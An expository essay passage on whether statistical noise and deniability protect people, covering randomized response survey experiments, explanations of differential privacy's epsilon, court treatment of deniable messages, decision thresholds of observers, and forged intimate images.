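Sometimes an estimate is impossible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nurses have used drugs, and half of the other 900 refuse to say yes when the coin toss requires it. The researcher would get about 188 yeses on average instead of 300, and her formula would put the share of nurses who have used drugs at 2 × (0.188 − 0.25), or about −12%. A slightly negative estimate can arise by chance when a trait is rare, but one this low means that many people didn't follow the instructions.

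### The fear of being misread

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, ran nine experiments on this problem. In most of them, randomized response produced a lower estimate than a direct question, and in several the estimate was negative. They attribute this to respondents worrying that others would interpret an innocent answer as an admission.

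In two of the experiments, the bad estimates disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, or was only described that way. Confusing instructions could also have produced bad estimates, but that effect shouldn't depend on whether the behavior is shameful. People have little reason to fear a false yes about something admirable. In another experiment, a simple change to the procedure, meant to ease the worry about misinterpretation, reduced the problem, particularly in situations that made the worry stronger.

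The worry is reasonable, since even a manager who understands the coins perfectly will suspect an innocent nurse more after a yes. Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, describe the choice she faces with a simple model. A respondent gains λ (lambda) from answering truthfully, because people dislike lying. She loses ξ (xi) multiplied by the probability that the interviewer gives to her belonging to the stigmatized group:

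payoff = λ × (1 if truthful, 0 if not) − ξ × P(stigmatized | answer).

Suppose half of the population belongs to the group and the interviewer expects honest answers. After a direct question, he is certain whether the respondent is a member. A member who lies therefore avoids all of ξ, and she will tell the truth only if λ is at least as large as ξ. With Warner's spinner at *p* = 0.75, the interviewer puts the probability that she is a member at 75% after a yes and 25% after a no. Lying now avoids only half of ξ, so λ needs to be only half as large for her to tell the truth.

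But the model also assumes that people outside the group dislike being mistaken for members just as much as members dislike being identified. They lose nothing by truthfully answering no to a direct question. With the spinner, one in four of them must say yes to be truthful and could avoid losing half of ξ by lying, so the noise gives them a reason to lie even as it reduces members' reason to do so.

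Blume and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory by assigning people to the two groups and using money to represent the costs of lying and stigma. Members told the truth significantly more often with randomization, but still far from always, even when the model allowed for complete honesty. The interviewers learned less than they did from direct questions because the extra honesty didn't make up for the information the noise removed.

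### People already caught for fraud

Randomized response did better with people who had something to hide. In *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues describe interviews in 1995 with people whom the authorities in three Dutch cities had penalized for social security fraud. The interviewers didn't know about the penalties, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would learn about the penalties. The interviewers asked whether they had ever failed to declare part of their income to the social security department.

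One group rolled two dice in private. They said yes if the total was 2, 3 or 4, said no if it was 11 or 12, and otherwise told the truth. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 5.5, by the same calculation as for the nurses.

Another group used cards, following a method that Kuk proposed in 1990. Each person drew one card from a stack that was 80% red and one from a stack that was 20% red. People whose true answer was yes named the color of the first card, and the others named the color of the second. Someone who committed fraud is four times as likely to say "red" as someone who didn't, but nobody has to answer yes.

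An estimated 49% of people admitted the fraud with the cards and 43% with the dice, compared with 25% when an interviewer asked directly and 19% when people typed their answers into a computer. Randomized response roughly doubled the share of honest answers, but at least half of the people still denied something they had already been penalized for. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that some of them may not have thought of it as fraud, since the authorities also counted late reporting of a new job as fraud. They also think the methods removed much of the embarrassment but less of the fear of consequences.

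The dice and card procedures made some people more suspicious. Interviewers rated 72% of those who used dice or cards as not distrustful, compared with 83% of those they asked directly. They also judged that 17% of dice users and 21% of card users found the procedure hard to understand.

Misunderstanding could account for some of the apparent success. If everyone had named a color at random, the formula for the cards would have given an estimate of 50%. If everyone had said yes or no at random after rolling the dice, the formula for the dice would have given 44%. Both figures are very close to what the researchers found.

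But a second survey suggests that people can follow the card method. When Van der Heijden and colleagues used it with the general Dutch population, they estimated car ownership at 68%, compared with 67% from a direct question. Their estimate of voting for an extreme right-wing party was zero, close to the actual result. Widespread random answering would have pulled both figures toward 50%. However, the people caught for fraud had much less schooling than the general population, and some spoke little Dutch, so they may have found the cards harder to use.

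All of these people were guilty, so the experiment couldn't detect false positives or show whether innocent people would have been willing to say yes after rolling a 3.

### Dice games with known cheating

Höglinger and Jann designed an experiment that included both guilty and innocent people. In late 2013 they recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered each a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. Some participants privately predicted the roll of an online die, then reported whether they were right. Honest players would win one time in six. The share who claimed to have won was about 25 percentage points higher, so about a quarter of this group had cheated. Other participants won if they rolled a six. They could have guessed that the software was recording their rolls, and only about 5% cheated.

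The survey then asked participants whether they had reported the game honestly. Some answered directly, and the others used one of three procedures.

- **Forced response.** The participant secretly picked one of twelve boxes on the screen and then revealed what was in them. Her box told her to answer truthfully, to say yes or to say no.
- **Unrelated question.** The participant thought of an acquaintance's house number. If it began with 1 to 5, she answered the question about cheating, and otherwise she answered a harmless one about her mother's birthday.
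- **Crosswise model.** The participant saw the sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether her mother was born in January or February. She said only whether her two answers were the same or different.

The crosswise model is statistically equivalent to Warner's spinner. Most people's mothers were born in other months, so someone with the sensitive trait is about five times as likely to answer "different" as someone without it. But neither answer sounds like a confession, and nobody has to say anything false. The randomness comes from the mother's birthday, so the method protects Ruth only from observers who don't know the date.

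In the prediction game, Höglinger and Jann couldn't identify individual cheats, but they could estimate how the cheats had answered as a group. Everyone who reported losing had been honest, so Höglinger and Jann used those players' replies to measure how often each procedure wrongly counted honest players as cheats. They assumed that honest winners had answered the same way, and attributed the remaining admissions of cheating to the cheats.

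When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters admitted cheating. Forced response did no better. The unrelated question method raised the figure to 15%, which was not a statistically significant increase, and the crosswise model raised it to 28%. But the crosswise model also estimated that 10.7% of the honest players had cheated. Its overall estimate of cheating was about 15%, closer to the true 25% than the other methods' estimates, which were all below 5%. By these rates, about half of that 15% came from people who hadn't cheated.

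In the other game, about 70% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly, and none of the special procedures did better. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheats used the privacy to lie. When asked directly, they knew that a lie could be checked against the recorded roll, but randomized response made a false "no" deniable too. The crosswise model wrongly counted 11.9% of the honest players as cheats. Forced response gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating because some participants said no when the instruction in their box was to say yes.

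This result covers one small dishonest act in one online population, but the pattern fits John and colleagues' explanation. Participants avoided false confessions when the procedure required them to say yes, but false positives appeared when they could no longer tell which reply looked guilty.

### Asking about things that almost nobody has done

*Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) checked the crosswise model in a German online survey of 1,685 people. The survey asked whether people had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Both are extremely rare in Germany. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8% and 5%.

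Wolter and Diekmann's *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* repeated the test in 2019 with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, adding a question about dengue fever. Estimates from the crosswise model reached 15%, when the true rate was practically zero. The study also tested a list method, in which people say only how many statements on a list are true of them, and researchers compare the counts for lists with and without the sensitive statement. On average, its estimates weren't significantly different from zero.

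Careless answers explain part of the error. Someone who clicks at random chooses "different" half the time, so the formula gives an estimate of 50% for a group of such people. If nobody had the trait and 16% of people clicked at random, the estimate would be 8%. Wolter and Diekmann found more false positives among people who rushed through the questionnaire. The harmless questions also caused some of the error, because the share of people who would answer yes to some of them differed from what the researchers had assumed. They report that leaving out the problematic questions in the 2017 survey would have cut the estimate for Chagas disease from 5% to 1%, but the one for organ transplants only from 8% to 6%.

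*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) notes that between 2% and 19% of people in earlier studies admitted answering at random, though some of them may have misunderstood the procedure instead. To avoid relying on such admissions, Sayed and colleagues add a control question in the same format whose correct answer they already know. Someone who answers at random gets it wrong half the time, so they use the share of wrong answers to correct the main estimate. They applied a version of this method to four surveys of elite athletes about doping. The correction can substantially reduce the estimated share of athletes who dope, though nobody knows the true share.

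Careful respondents may also distrust the method. An earlier analysis of the same doping surveys found that some athletes chose "different" whatever the truth was, apparently because it seemed the safer reply. The researchers had designed the question so that neither reply would look safer.

### Where the balance lies

Several meta-analyses, which combine many studies, conclude that randomized response works better on average than direct questions. One from 2005 by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues mainly covers paper and face-to-face surveys from before 2000, and its results vary widely. Sayed and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis that reached the same conclusion, and Wolter and Diekmann cite two from 2020, on randomized response and the list method, that also reached it.

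However, most of the underlying experiments assume that a higher estimate is a better one, and the false positives undermine that assumption. The 2005 review found only six published studies in 35 years that compared individual answers with the truth, and Höglinger and Jann knew of five more by 2018. Some of these studied only guilty people, as the Dutch researchers did. An economist writing on the World Bank's Development Impact blog concludes that indirect methods often give different results from direct questions, but that researchers don't know which of them, if any, is right.

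When an interviewer asks the questions, randomized response can persuade some people to admit things they would otherwise hide. In online surveys, it has mostly failed to improve on direct questions. The method protects the guilty only if innocent people accept the risk of a false yes, and the evidence that they do is weak in both settings.

### When noise feels like lying

A phone or browser can avoid refusals by adding the noise itself, as Chrome did. The user then only has to decide whether to take part, and perhaps how much noise to use.

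*Towards Understanding Differential Privacy* (Bullek, Garboski and colleagues, 2017) studied this choice with 228 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined a Facebook feature that would publish their answers to personal questions, for example about drug use and infidelity, on their profiles. Before each answer, a virtual spinner landed on an instruction to answer truthfully, say yes or say no. Three spinners landed on the truth instruction 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. By the usual calculation, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3, 4 and 9.

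Participants trusted the noisier spinners more and felt more comfortable with them, though they hardly distinguished between the 40% and 60% spinners. When they had to choose a spinner for a last, highly sensitive question, more than three quarters chose the noisiest one.

But among the rest, more than twice as many chose the least private spinner as chose the middle one. Several explained that it was the least likely to make them lie, and one wrote, "I don't like to lie". These participants also tended to be more trusting in daily life, for example about lending money to friends. Bullek and colleagues report that they chose this spinner despite having shown that they understood the technique, so a clearer explanation of the mathematics might not have changed their minds.

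Warner raised a similar concern in 1965. A Facebook user's friends may also not know about the spinner, and Bullek and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have worried that friends would misread their answers.

In *On the comprehensibility and perceived privacy protection of indirect questioning techniques*, Hoffmann, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues found that people considered indirect questions more private than direct ones. To the researchers' surprise, how well people understood a technique was unrelated to how much privacy they thought it gave them.

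### Descriptions that leave out ε

Most people will know about a system's noise only from a company's description of it. For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected more than 70 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, sorted them into six themes and wrote a typical description for each. Across two surveys, 2,424 Americans imagined that a friend had asked them to share their salary with a transparency project, or that a doctor had asked them to share their medical records with a research charity.

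People cared about the leaks that differential privacy can prevent, and were more willing to share their data when the researchers told them that such leaks couldn't happen. The descriptions also changed which leaks people expected the system to prevent, but those expectations depended on the wording rather than on how the system worked. Under the central model, a patient who read such a description might wrongly believe that a hacker who broke into the charity's computers couldn't read her records.

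None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share. An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues had found that people were more willing to share when promised differential privacy. Cummings and colleagues point out that Xiong's team showed the description again to people who misunderstood it and excluded those who still didn't understand, which few companies would do with their customers.

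A description can also be accurate but tell people very little. A company that says it "adds noise" could mean strong noise (an ε of 0.1) or almost none (an ε of 8). Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (*What Are the Chances?*, 2023) use the term "privacy theater" for presenting meaningless protection as if it were meaningful. They note that many organizations mention ε only in technical documents, if at all.

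One study of 963 Americans tested ways to explain how added noise protects people. Participants imagined that their employer was asking everyone on their team whether they felt adequately supported by their manager. In the scenario, they wanted to say no, but the manager might punish them for it. The company would know the true answers but give the manager only a count of the noes with noise added.

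The researchers translated ε into the manager's chance of reaching the right conclusion. In the worst case, he knows that everyone else will say yes, so the true count is either 0 or 1. He concludes that the employee said no if the noised count is above one half. If she said yes or didn't take part, the noise will mislead him in a share of cases equal to

½ × e^(−ε/2).

If she said no, he reaches the wrong conclusion in the same share of cases. The table gives their figures for 100 possible reports and the equivalent figures for a single answer protected by randomized response at the same ε.

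| ε | Noised count: he concludes "no" though she didn't say it | Noised count: he concludes "no" and she did say it | Randomized response: the same two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 | 48 and 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 | 38 and 62 |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 | 12 and 88 |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 | 2 and 98 |

Some participants read these odds as a sentence, and others read the sentence and also saw the odds as a grid of small icons. A third group saw examples of the noised counts that the manager might receive, some of them fractions or negative numbers. People who saw the odds judged the risk more accurately than people who saw the sample counts. They were also more likely than people who read a standard description without ε to feel they had enough information to decide. People who saw the sample counts felt less informed than people who read a plain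 account of the situation with no privacy protection.

No explanation made people feel they understood the protection much better. But people who were given information about ε, in any form, were more willing to share their answers than those who read the standard description. They were less willing when ε was higher and the protection weaker, so they were responding to its strength and not just to being told about it. Disclosing ε therefore helps organizations that add a lot of noise, while those that add little have a reason to leave it out.

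The scenario was imaginary, and an employee with a real manager might be more cautious. The researchers also explained the odds only to the employee, so she would have to guess whether her manager understood them.

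## Whether observers accept a denial

Suppose Ruth's manager does understand the coins. He has seen that she answered yes, and she tells him that the second coin made her say it. Premise 4 is true only if he finds this credible and treats her as he would a nurse whose answer he didn't know. The best evidence on how people respond to such denials comes from messaging apps, whose designers have worked for two decades to let users deny what they wrote.

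### Messages that someone could have forged

In 2016, WikiLeaks published about 58,000 emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The campaign said someone had doctored them. But mail servers had added digital signatures to the emails to protect against spam. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, and anyone can check it, so security researchers could show that the messages were unaltered.

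Signal and WhatsApp leave no such proof. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone uses a secret key that the two phones share to compute a short tag for the message. Bob's phone recomputes the tag, and if the tags match, Bob knows Alice wrote the message, because he didn't write it and nobody else has the key. But Bob could have made the tag himself, so it doesn't prove to a third person that Alice wrote the message. Alice has formal deniability, much as Ruth does.

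Ruth's denial is in most ways easier to believe than the denial of a message. A false message exists only if somebody forged it, and a listener can reasonably ask who would do that and why. A false yes needs no motive, because the coins produce one for a quarter of non-users. The survey's odds are also public, whereas nobody knows what share of screenshots are forgeries. But Ruth has to admit that she said yes and then explain a procedure few people have heard of. Research on messages therefore shows how people treat a record that might be false, but not how many would accept "that was the coin" as an explanation.

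### A governor on trial

Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, asked 1,200 Americans to imagine that they were jurors. A governor was on trial for taking a bribe, and the prosecution's evidence was a screenshot of a text conversation. Each participant read one of six replies from the defense:

- The screenshot is fake. (The defense offered no evidence for this.)
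- Two cryptographers testify, in technical language, that nothing proves who wrote the message.
- The cryptographers make the same point in plain language.
- The governor has to use an app that lets people change anything in a chat. The jurors see an obviously false example, in which the governor discusses a vacation on the moon.
- The app is the same, and the jurors can edit a chat themselves.
- The app is the same, and the governor's side had been sending fake messages all along, so that nobody could rely on a leaked one.

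In the first survey, 100 people read each reply. After the bare denial, 66% thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and 5% thought he probably hadn't. One in ten said the denial had made them more inclined to believe the accusation. For every reply that included supporting evidence, at most 29% believed the accusation (the paper's introduction gives the maximum as 26%).

Letting jurors edit a chat worked best. In that group, 13% believed the accusation and 34% thought the governor was innocent. Reitinger and colleagues tested three replies in a second survey, with 200 people for each. The editing tool again did better than the cryptographers' plain-language testimony, but not significantly better than telling jurors that the tool existed. Technical jargon made hardly any difference.

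About 70% of all participants said that they had faked a screenshot or could fake one. Two thirds of those who heard only the bare denial still believed the screenshot, so knowing that a record can be false doesn't seem to be enough to make people accept a denial. Ruth's manager may likewise know that the survey used coins and still read her yes as an admission. She might do better to have him run the procedure with a few colleagues and see how many false yeses it produces.

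The sixth reply is the closest to her situation, because the false material existed before anyone made an accusation. More of the jurors who heard it were sure of the governor's innocence than in any other group, but unusually many were sure of his guilt. Reitinger and colleagues think preparing fakes in advance may have seemed suspicious to some jurors, even though the defense had said he was required to use the app. The silly example may also have led people to think they could easily tell fakes from real messages.

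Most jurors who saw evidence of forgery didn't accept the denial. Depending on the reply, between 39% and 59% thought guilt and innocence equally likely, and nearly all of them voted to acquit. The experiment therefore shows how far jurors will act on a doubt when they know a conviction is at stake. It also left out almost everything else a real juror would hear. In a pilot version about a press leak, four participants struggled to judge the denial without knowing the politician's history, so the researchers moved the story to a courtroom.

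### Claims about friends

Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023), in *Cryptographic Deniability*, asked 664 Americans about situations closer to daily life. In one, someone tells you that another person has been speaking badly of you, and participants rated how far they would trust the claim, from 1 to 10. When someone they considered untrustworthy accused a trusted friend, the average rating was 2.9 if the accuser only told them about it and 6.2 if the accuser showed them the chat on a phone.

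Chats increased trust nearly as much among people who thought they were easy to forge as among people who thought they were hard to forge. A chat could also make participants less confident in their own memory. If an untrustworthy person claimed that participants owed $50 for a dinner, and they couldn't remember it, the average rating was 4.5 for a spoken claim and 7.7 with a chat in which they seemed to acknowledge the debt.

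In twelve preliminary interviews, nine people said they would completely trust a chat on a phone even if its owner had a history of lying. Some thought WhatsApp's strong encryption made forgery impossible. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit, but it doesn't stop the phone's owner from faking them.

Ruth may face the same problem, since her yes is also a written record. If it appears next to her name in a spreadsheet, a manager may give it more weight than a rumor, even if the rumor is better evidence.

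### What judges did

Yadav and colleagues also hired a law student to help search US court decisions, and found 228 that mention WhatsApp. Chats served as evidence in 155 of these, and in 79 of those the chats were strong enough to decide one side's case on their own. No judge rejected a chat because somebody might have forged it. In *United States v. Ojimba*, the defendant objected that many messages were incomplete and that hackers could tamper with WhatsApp. The judge overruled the objection because the defendant had no persuasive evidence for it, and said he could attack the messages' reliability before the jury.

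Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan (2025), in *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, read 341 Swiss criminal decisions in French and Italian from the lower two levels of courts. Someone disputed the messages in only two of the 140 decisions that relied on WhatsApp chats. In one, a woman suggested that the messages or the sender's name had been altered. The judges found this unconvincing, declined to have the phones examined, and added that proof of forgery wouldn't have changed the outcome. In the other, a man said that an impostor had written to the victim from a new number, and the judges thought the story far-fetched.

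Nobody in either set of cases made the cryptographic argument. In *Value of deniability*, the computer scientist Gutmann (2014) had called technical deniability "a geek fantasy" that would mostly annoy a judge. The records don't show whether he was right. In 138 of the 140 Swiss cases nobody disputed the chats, presumably often because they were genuine and other evidence supported them. The denials in the other two were weak, so we can infer little from them about how a court would treat a good one.

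Collins and colleagues conclude that messaging companies should either make deniability practical or stop claiming to offer it. They propose letting Signal users edit any message stored on their own phones, including those they received, so that everybody would know how easily a chat can be changed. Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, built such a version of Signal and gave it to 35 students, who used it in a staged quarrel between roommates about rent. The students found it easy to use and understood how it affected the reliability of a chat. They disagreed about when it would be right to use it, and most said it wouldn't make them change apps.

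### Why courts admit evidence that could be false

In *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, Leiken and Park (2026) think the judges acted correctly. Witnesses can lie, people can fake letters, and the police can plant a weapon. If courts excluded everything someone could have faked, they would have almost nothing left to consider. Courts ask for a reason to think this particular item is false, and the mere possibility that it is false isn't one.

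Under US federal rules, a party that wants to use a chat must first offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the chat is what the party says it is. Usually the phone's owner testifies to this, and the other side can cross-examine the owner or produce its own copy of the conversation. The chat must also be relevant, meaning it has some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Almost any likelihood ratio other than 1 would meet this test, including the ratio of 3 for Ruth's yes in the survey. Judges can still exclude relevant evidence for other reasons, such as unfair prejudice.

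Leiken and Park's main historical example is Alger Hiss, a former US official whose trials in the late 1940s centered on typed documents that he insisted were forgeries. The court let the jury see them, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. Lawyers argued about the case for years and decided to leave the rules of evidence unchanged, although people still dispute whether the documents were genuine.

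In place of deniability, Leiken and Park propose that designers think about credibility, which has three parts:

- **Retention** is how long a record lasts unless somebody does something about it. A conversation during a walk in the woods leaves no record, while an email may last for decades.
- **Ease of forgery** is the effort that an ordinary person would need to make a convincing fake. An algorithm that only a programmer could run doesn't make forgery easy in this sense.
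- **The threshold of believability** is how good a fake has to be for a particular audience. A clumsily edited photo may convince a few friends on Instagram, then fail as soon as journalists look at it closely.

A noised answer does very well on the second of these, since a false yes takes no effort. The researcher decides whether to keep the individual answers. If she deletes them after counting them, Ruth no longer has to rely on her manager's understanding of probability. The threshold depends on the manager and on what else he knows about Ruth, and no ε covers that auxiliary information.

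Yadav and colleagues and Collins and colleagues call deniability ineffective because courts accept the chats. Leiken and Park reply that it works by depriving the accuser of a mathematical proof, so the case has to rest on witnesses and circumstances. Their argument is persuasive about courts, but it depends on safeguards such as cross-examination, penalties for perjury and an opponent with a copy of the chat. Ruth's manager can decide about her without any of these. Leiken and Park also accept that jurors are quicker to suspect that a witness is lying than that a chat is forged.

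### How sure an observer has to be

Even an observer who accepts the doubt completely may act against Ruth. Whether he does depends on how he weighs two mistakes. Write *M* for the harm, as he sees it, of doing nothing about someone who uses drugs, and *F* for the harm of acting against someone who doesn't. If he thinks there is a probability *p* that Ruth uses drugs, acting seems better to him when

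*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, Kaplan and Cullison first applied decision theory of this kind to standards of proof in the late 1960s.

Suppose the manager considers leaving a nurse who uses drugs on the ward, where he worries she will harm a patient, four times as bad as moving an innocent nurse off it. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, his threshold for moving a nurse is 1/5, or 20%. Before the survey, he thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth uses drugs. The expected harm is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 if he leaves her alone and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if he moves her, so he leaves her alone. Her yes answer raises the probability to 25%. The expected harm is now 0.25 × 4 = 1 if he leaves her alone and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 if he moves her, so he moves her.

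He has reasoned correctly about the coins. If Ruth tells him that she has never used drugs, he can sincerely answer that she is probably telling the truth, by odds of three to one, and move her anyway. She has lost her place on the ward even though formal deniability worked as designed.

A stricter privacy budget could have prevented this. The table shows how strong the evidence from a single yes can be before it raises an observer's belief from 10% to his threshold. The thresholds are illustrative, since courts don't put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt".

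| Observer | Acts above | Largest likelihood ratio that stays within the threshold | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | 95% | 171 | 5.1 |
| Civil court | 50% | 9 | 2.2 |
| Ruth's manager | 20% | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Officer who vets staff for secret work | 12% | 1.23 | 0.20 |

The same answer can therefore be harmless in a criminal trial but very damaging in a security check. A designer who sets ε needs to know who might see the answers and what they could do with them. Collins and colleagues similarly call on designers of messaging apps to say which audiences a message is supposed to be deniable to.

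The threshold also reflects only the harms that the observer cares about. A security service that turns down an innocent applicant loses one candidate out of many, while the applicant may lose a career, so the service has a low threshold. More noise can't change how the service weighs the applicant's loss, but a law can. If nurses could win enough compensation for wrongful removal to make it as bad for the hospital as leaving a drug user on the ward, the manager's threshold would rise to 50%, and a yes at ε = ln 3 would no longer be enough to remove a nurse.

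Some observers have no threshold for believing a denial. Suppose an insurer expects a drug user to cost it $10,000 a year more than other customers. Before Ruth answers, it puts the chance that she uses drugs at 10% and adds $1,000 to her premium. It adds $2,500 instead if she says yes, and about $360 if she says no. Any ε above zero changes the price a little, so the insurer never has to decide whether it believes her. The nurses as a group pay no more than before, but non-users who said yes by chance pay more, which offsets the lower premiums of those who said no.

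For a spouse, the easiest response is usually to look further. One answer with a 25% posterior is unlikely to end a marriage, but it may be reason enough to search a drawer or read someone's messages. The manager could order drug tests. If he tested all 1,000 nurses in a hospital with 100 users, he would find one user for every ten tests. If he tested only the 300 who said yes, he would find 75 users, or one for every four tests. A user among the 300 could still deny what her answer implied, but it would have led to a test that exposed her.

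### Judging people by statistics alone

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it is ever right to hold someone responsible on probability alone. In the standard example, from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one stood aside. If prosecutors charge one prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 96%. Most people feel a court shouldn't convict him.

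One argument for that feeling is that the evidence isn't about him in particular, since it would be the same if he were the one who stood aside. It would also justify convicting each of the other 24, so a court that accepted it could convict all 25 while knowing that one was innocent. On this view, a person is entitled to be judged on what he did rather than on a figure about his group.

The main counterargument is that all evidence carries a risk of error. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that the 4% risk in the prisoner's case is explicit, while the risk in an eyewitness's testimony is hidden. He doubts that this difference matters much morally, though he grants that the intuition is stubborn. If eyewitnesses were right 90% of the time, a court that trusted them but refused the 96% case would be choosing the method that convicts more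 innocent people. Allen and Smiciklas, in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, argue that US law doesn't have the general aversion to statistics that this literature assumes, and that even bare statistics can support a verdict if they are reliable enough.

Ruth's answer falls between the two kinds of evidence. The manager's initial 10% is a bare statistic about nurses, while Ruth's yes is evidence about her, since she would have been less likely to give it if she had never used drugs. But her yes depends only weakly on whether she has. When 100 of 1,000 nurses have used drugs, only 50 of the 300 yeses come from users whose first coin told them to answer truthfully. The second coin produced the other 250, which would have been the same whatever those nurses had done. Someone who accepts the first argument therefore has a strong reason not to punish Ruth for a yes at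 ε = ln 3. At ε = 4, chance produces only about 18 of the 114 yeses, so her answer is much more like ordinary testimony.

Shaviro's point about visible error may also help her in practice. The survey's false yeses are part of its published design, and a manager may hesitate to act on evidence with a stated error rate, even if he would act on gossip that is wrong more often. Whether he hesitates is a matter of his conscience and the law he works under, and neither the coin flips nor the value of ε gives him a reason to decide either way.

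### Observers who need no proof

The thresholds above assume that the observer wants to be right. An interrogator or a violent partner may not care, or may already be convinced. In theory, deniable encryption makes it pointless to force a person to hand over a key, because she can always produce a false one that reveals an innocent message. Leiken and Park object that this argument carries little weight with someone who believes, for reasons outside the mathematics, that he probably has the real message.

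Deniability can also make it harder to satisfy someone who doesn't accept a denial. Some disk encryption software lets people create a hidden section that opens only with a second password, so they can give up the first and appear to have cooperated. An interrogator who knows about this feature can keep demanding another password from someone who has none. Similarly, when Ruth's coins tell her to answer honestly and she says no, her answer can't clear her with an employer who has decided that she is a user.

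Other observers treat the protection itself as a sign of guilt. In one of the US cases that Yadav and colleagues read, an agent seeking a search warrant pointed out that criminals often use WhatsApp for its strong encryption. Collins and colleagues found a Swiss decision in which the judges held it against a defendant that his WhatsApp exchanges had disappeared from his phone. *Wink* (2022), a proposal for deniable messaging, assumes that the system is on mobile devices everywhere, because any user of a niche product would look suspect.

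The ε guarantee doesn't cover this kind of inference, because it limits what a report reveals, not what the choice to use noise reveals. Suppose nurses can choose between a direct question and the coins, and 60% of drug users choose the coins but only 20% of the others do. The choice then has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as a yes. A manager who sees that Ruth chose the coins raises his estimate that she uses drugs from 10% to 25% before he reads her answer, and to 50% if the answer is yes. Giving everybody the coins avoids this, just as Signal and WhatsApp make every conversation deniable by default.

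Deniability still has uses under coercion. Collins and colleagues cite interviews with activists from the Sudanese revolution, some of whom put decoy messages on their phones in case of arrest. A decoy can help if a soldier at a checkpoint looks at a phone for a minute before deciding whether to let its owner go, but it is less likely to help against an investigator who has the phone for a week.

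Noise added on a phone is also weak against someone who can seize the phone, because the software adds noise only to what it sends, and the true data usually stay on the device. Chrome's permanent noisy answer about a homepage, for example, hid the homepage from Google, but anyone with the computer could open the browser and see it.

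## Fabricated images and the claim that a real one is fake

Someone who wants to hurt Ruth doesn't need any true data about her. Under Premise 5, a fabricated video of her taking drugs does no damage once viewers accept that it is fake, because the harm depends on their believing it.

For that video the premise is roughly right, but her manager has to be very sure that it is fake. Suppose he starts, as before, with a 10% chance that she uses drugs, and moves a nurse off the ward if his estimate for her is above 20%. A genuine video would prove drug use, and a fake one would leave his estimate at 10%. If he thinks there is a 75% chance that the video is fake, his estimate becomes 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.5%, and he moves her. She keeps her place only if he is at least 89% sure that it is fake.

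### The argument that forgeries give cover

Premise 5 also supports a hopeful argument about people whose real pictures leak. Suppose a former boyfriend posts an intimate photo that Ruth once sent him.

1. AI has made convincing forgeries easy to produce, so they are common.
2. Any intimate picture could therefore be a forgery, even if it is in fact genuine.
3. Ruth can say that hers is fake, much as she could say that the coin made her answer yes.
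4. Viewers who find this credible stop holding the picture against her.

In *Position*, a paper mostly about forged sexual images, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) briefly argue that for victims of genuine leaks, "ambiguity offers a form of protective cover". They worry that software that labels pictures as authentic would remove this cover and confirm to abusers that the images are real. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, refers to his own defense of lying that a real image is fake. He holds that such a lie may be the only effective way to keep a private matter private, and that the public may have no valid interest in a correction.

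Good evidence supports the first step. Qiwei and colleagues cite estimates that users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, for 4.4 million images in one week around the start of 2026, up from about 311,000 the week before. More than 3 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized. In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes Slightly Altered Nonconsensual AI Images Are Taking Over X*, the image forensics expert Hany Farid says the volume and sophistication of the fakes on large platforms are "nothing we've seen before".

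Simple arithmetic supports the second step. If forgers make nine intimate pictures for every genuine one that leaks, a viewer who knows nothing else should think there is a 10% chance that Ruth's is genuine. If nine genuine pictures leak for every forgery, he should put the chance at 90%.

But if there are nine forged images for every real one leaked, nine people are victims of forgery for each person who can plausibly deny a real image. The survey also burdened the non-users who said yes by chance, but those nurses had agreed to take part.

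### Where the comparison with the coins fails

Unlike the survey's rate of false yeses, the rate of forgery isn't published. Requests to Grok rose about 14-fold in a week, so even a careful viewer's estimate of that rate could soon be badly out of date. Without a known rate, there is no ε to limit how strongly a picture can count against the person in it.

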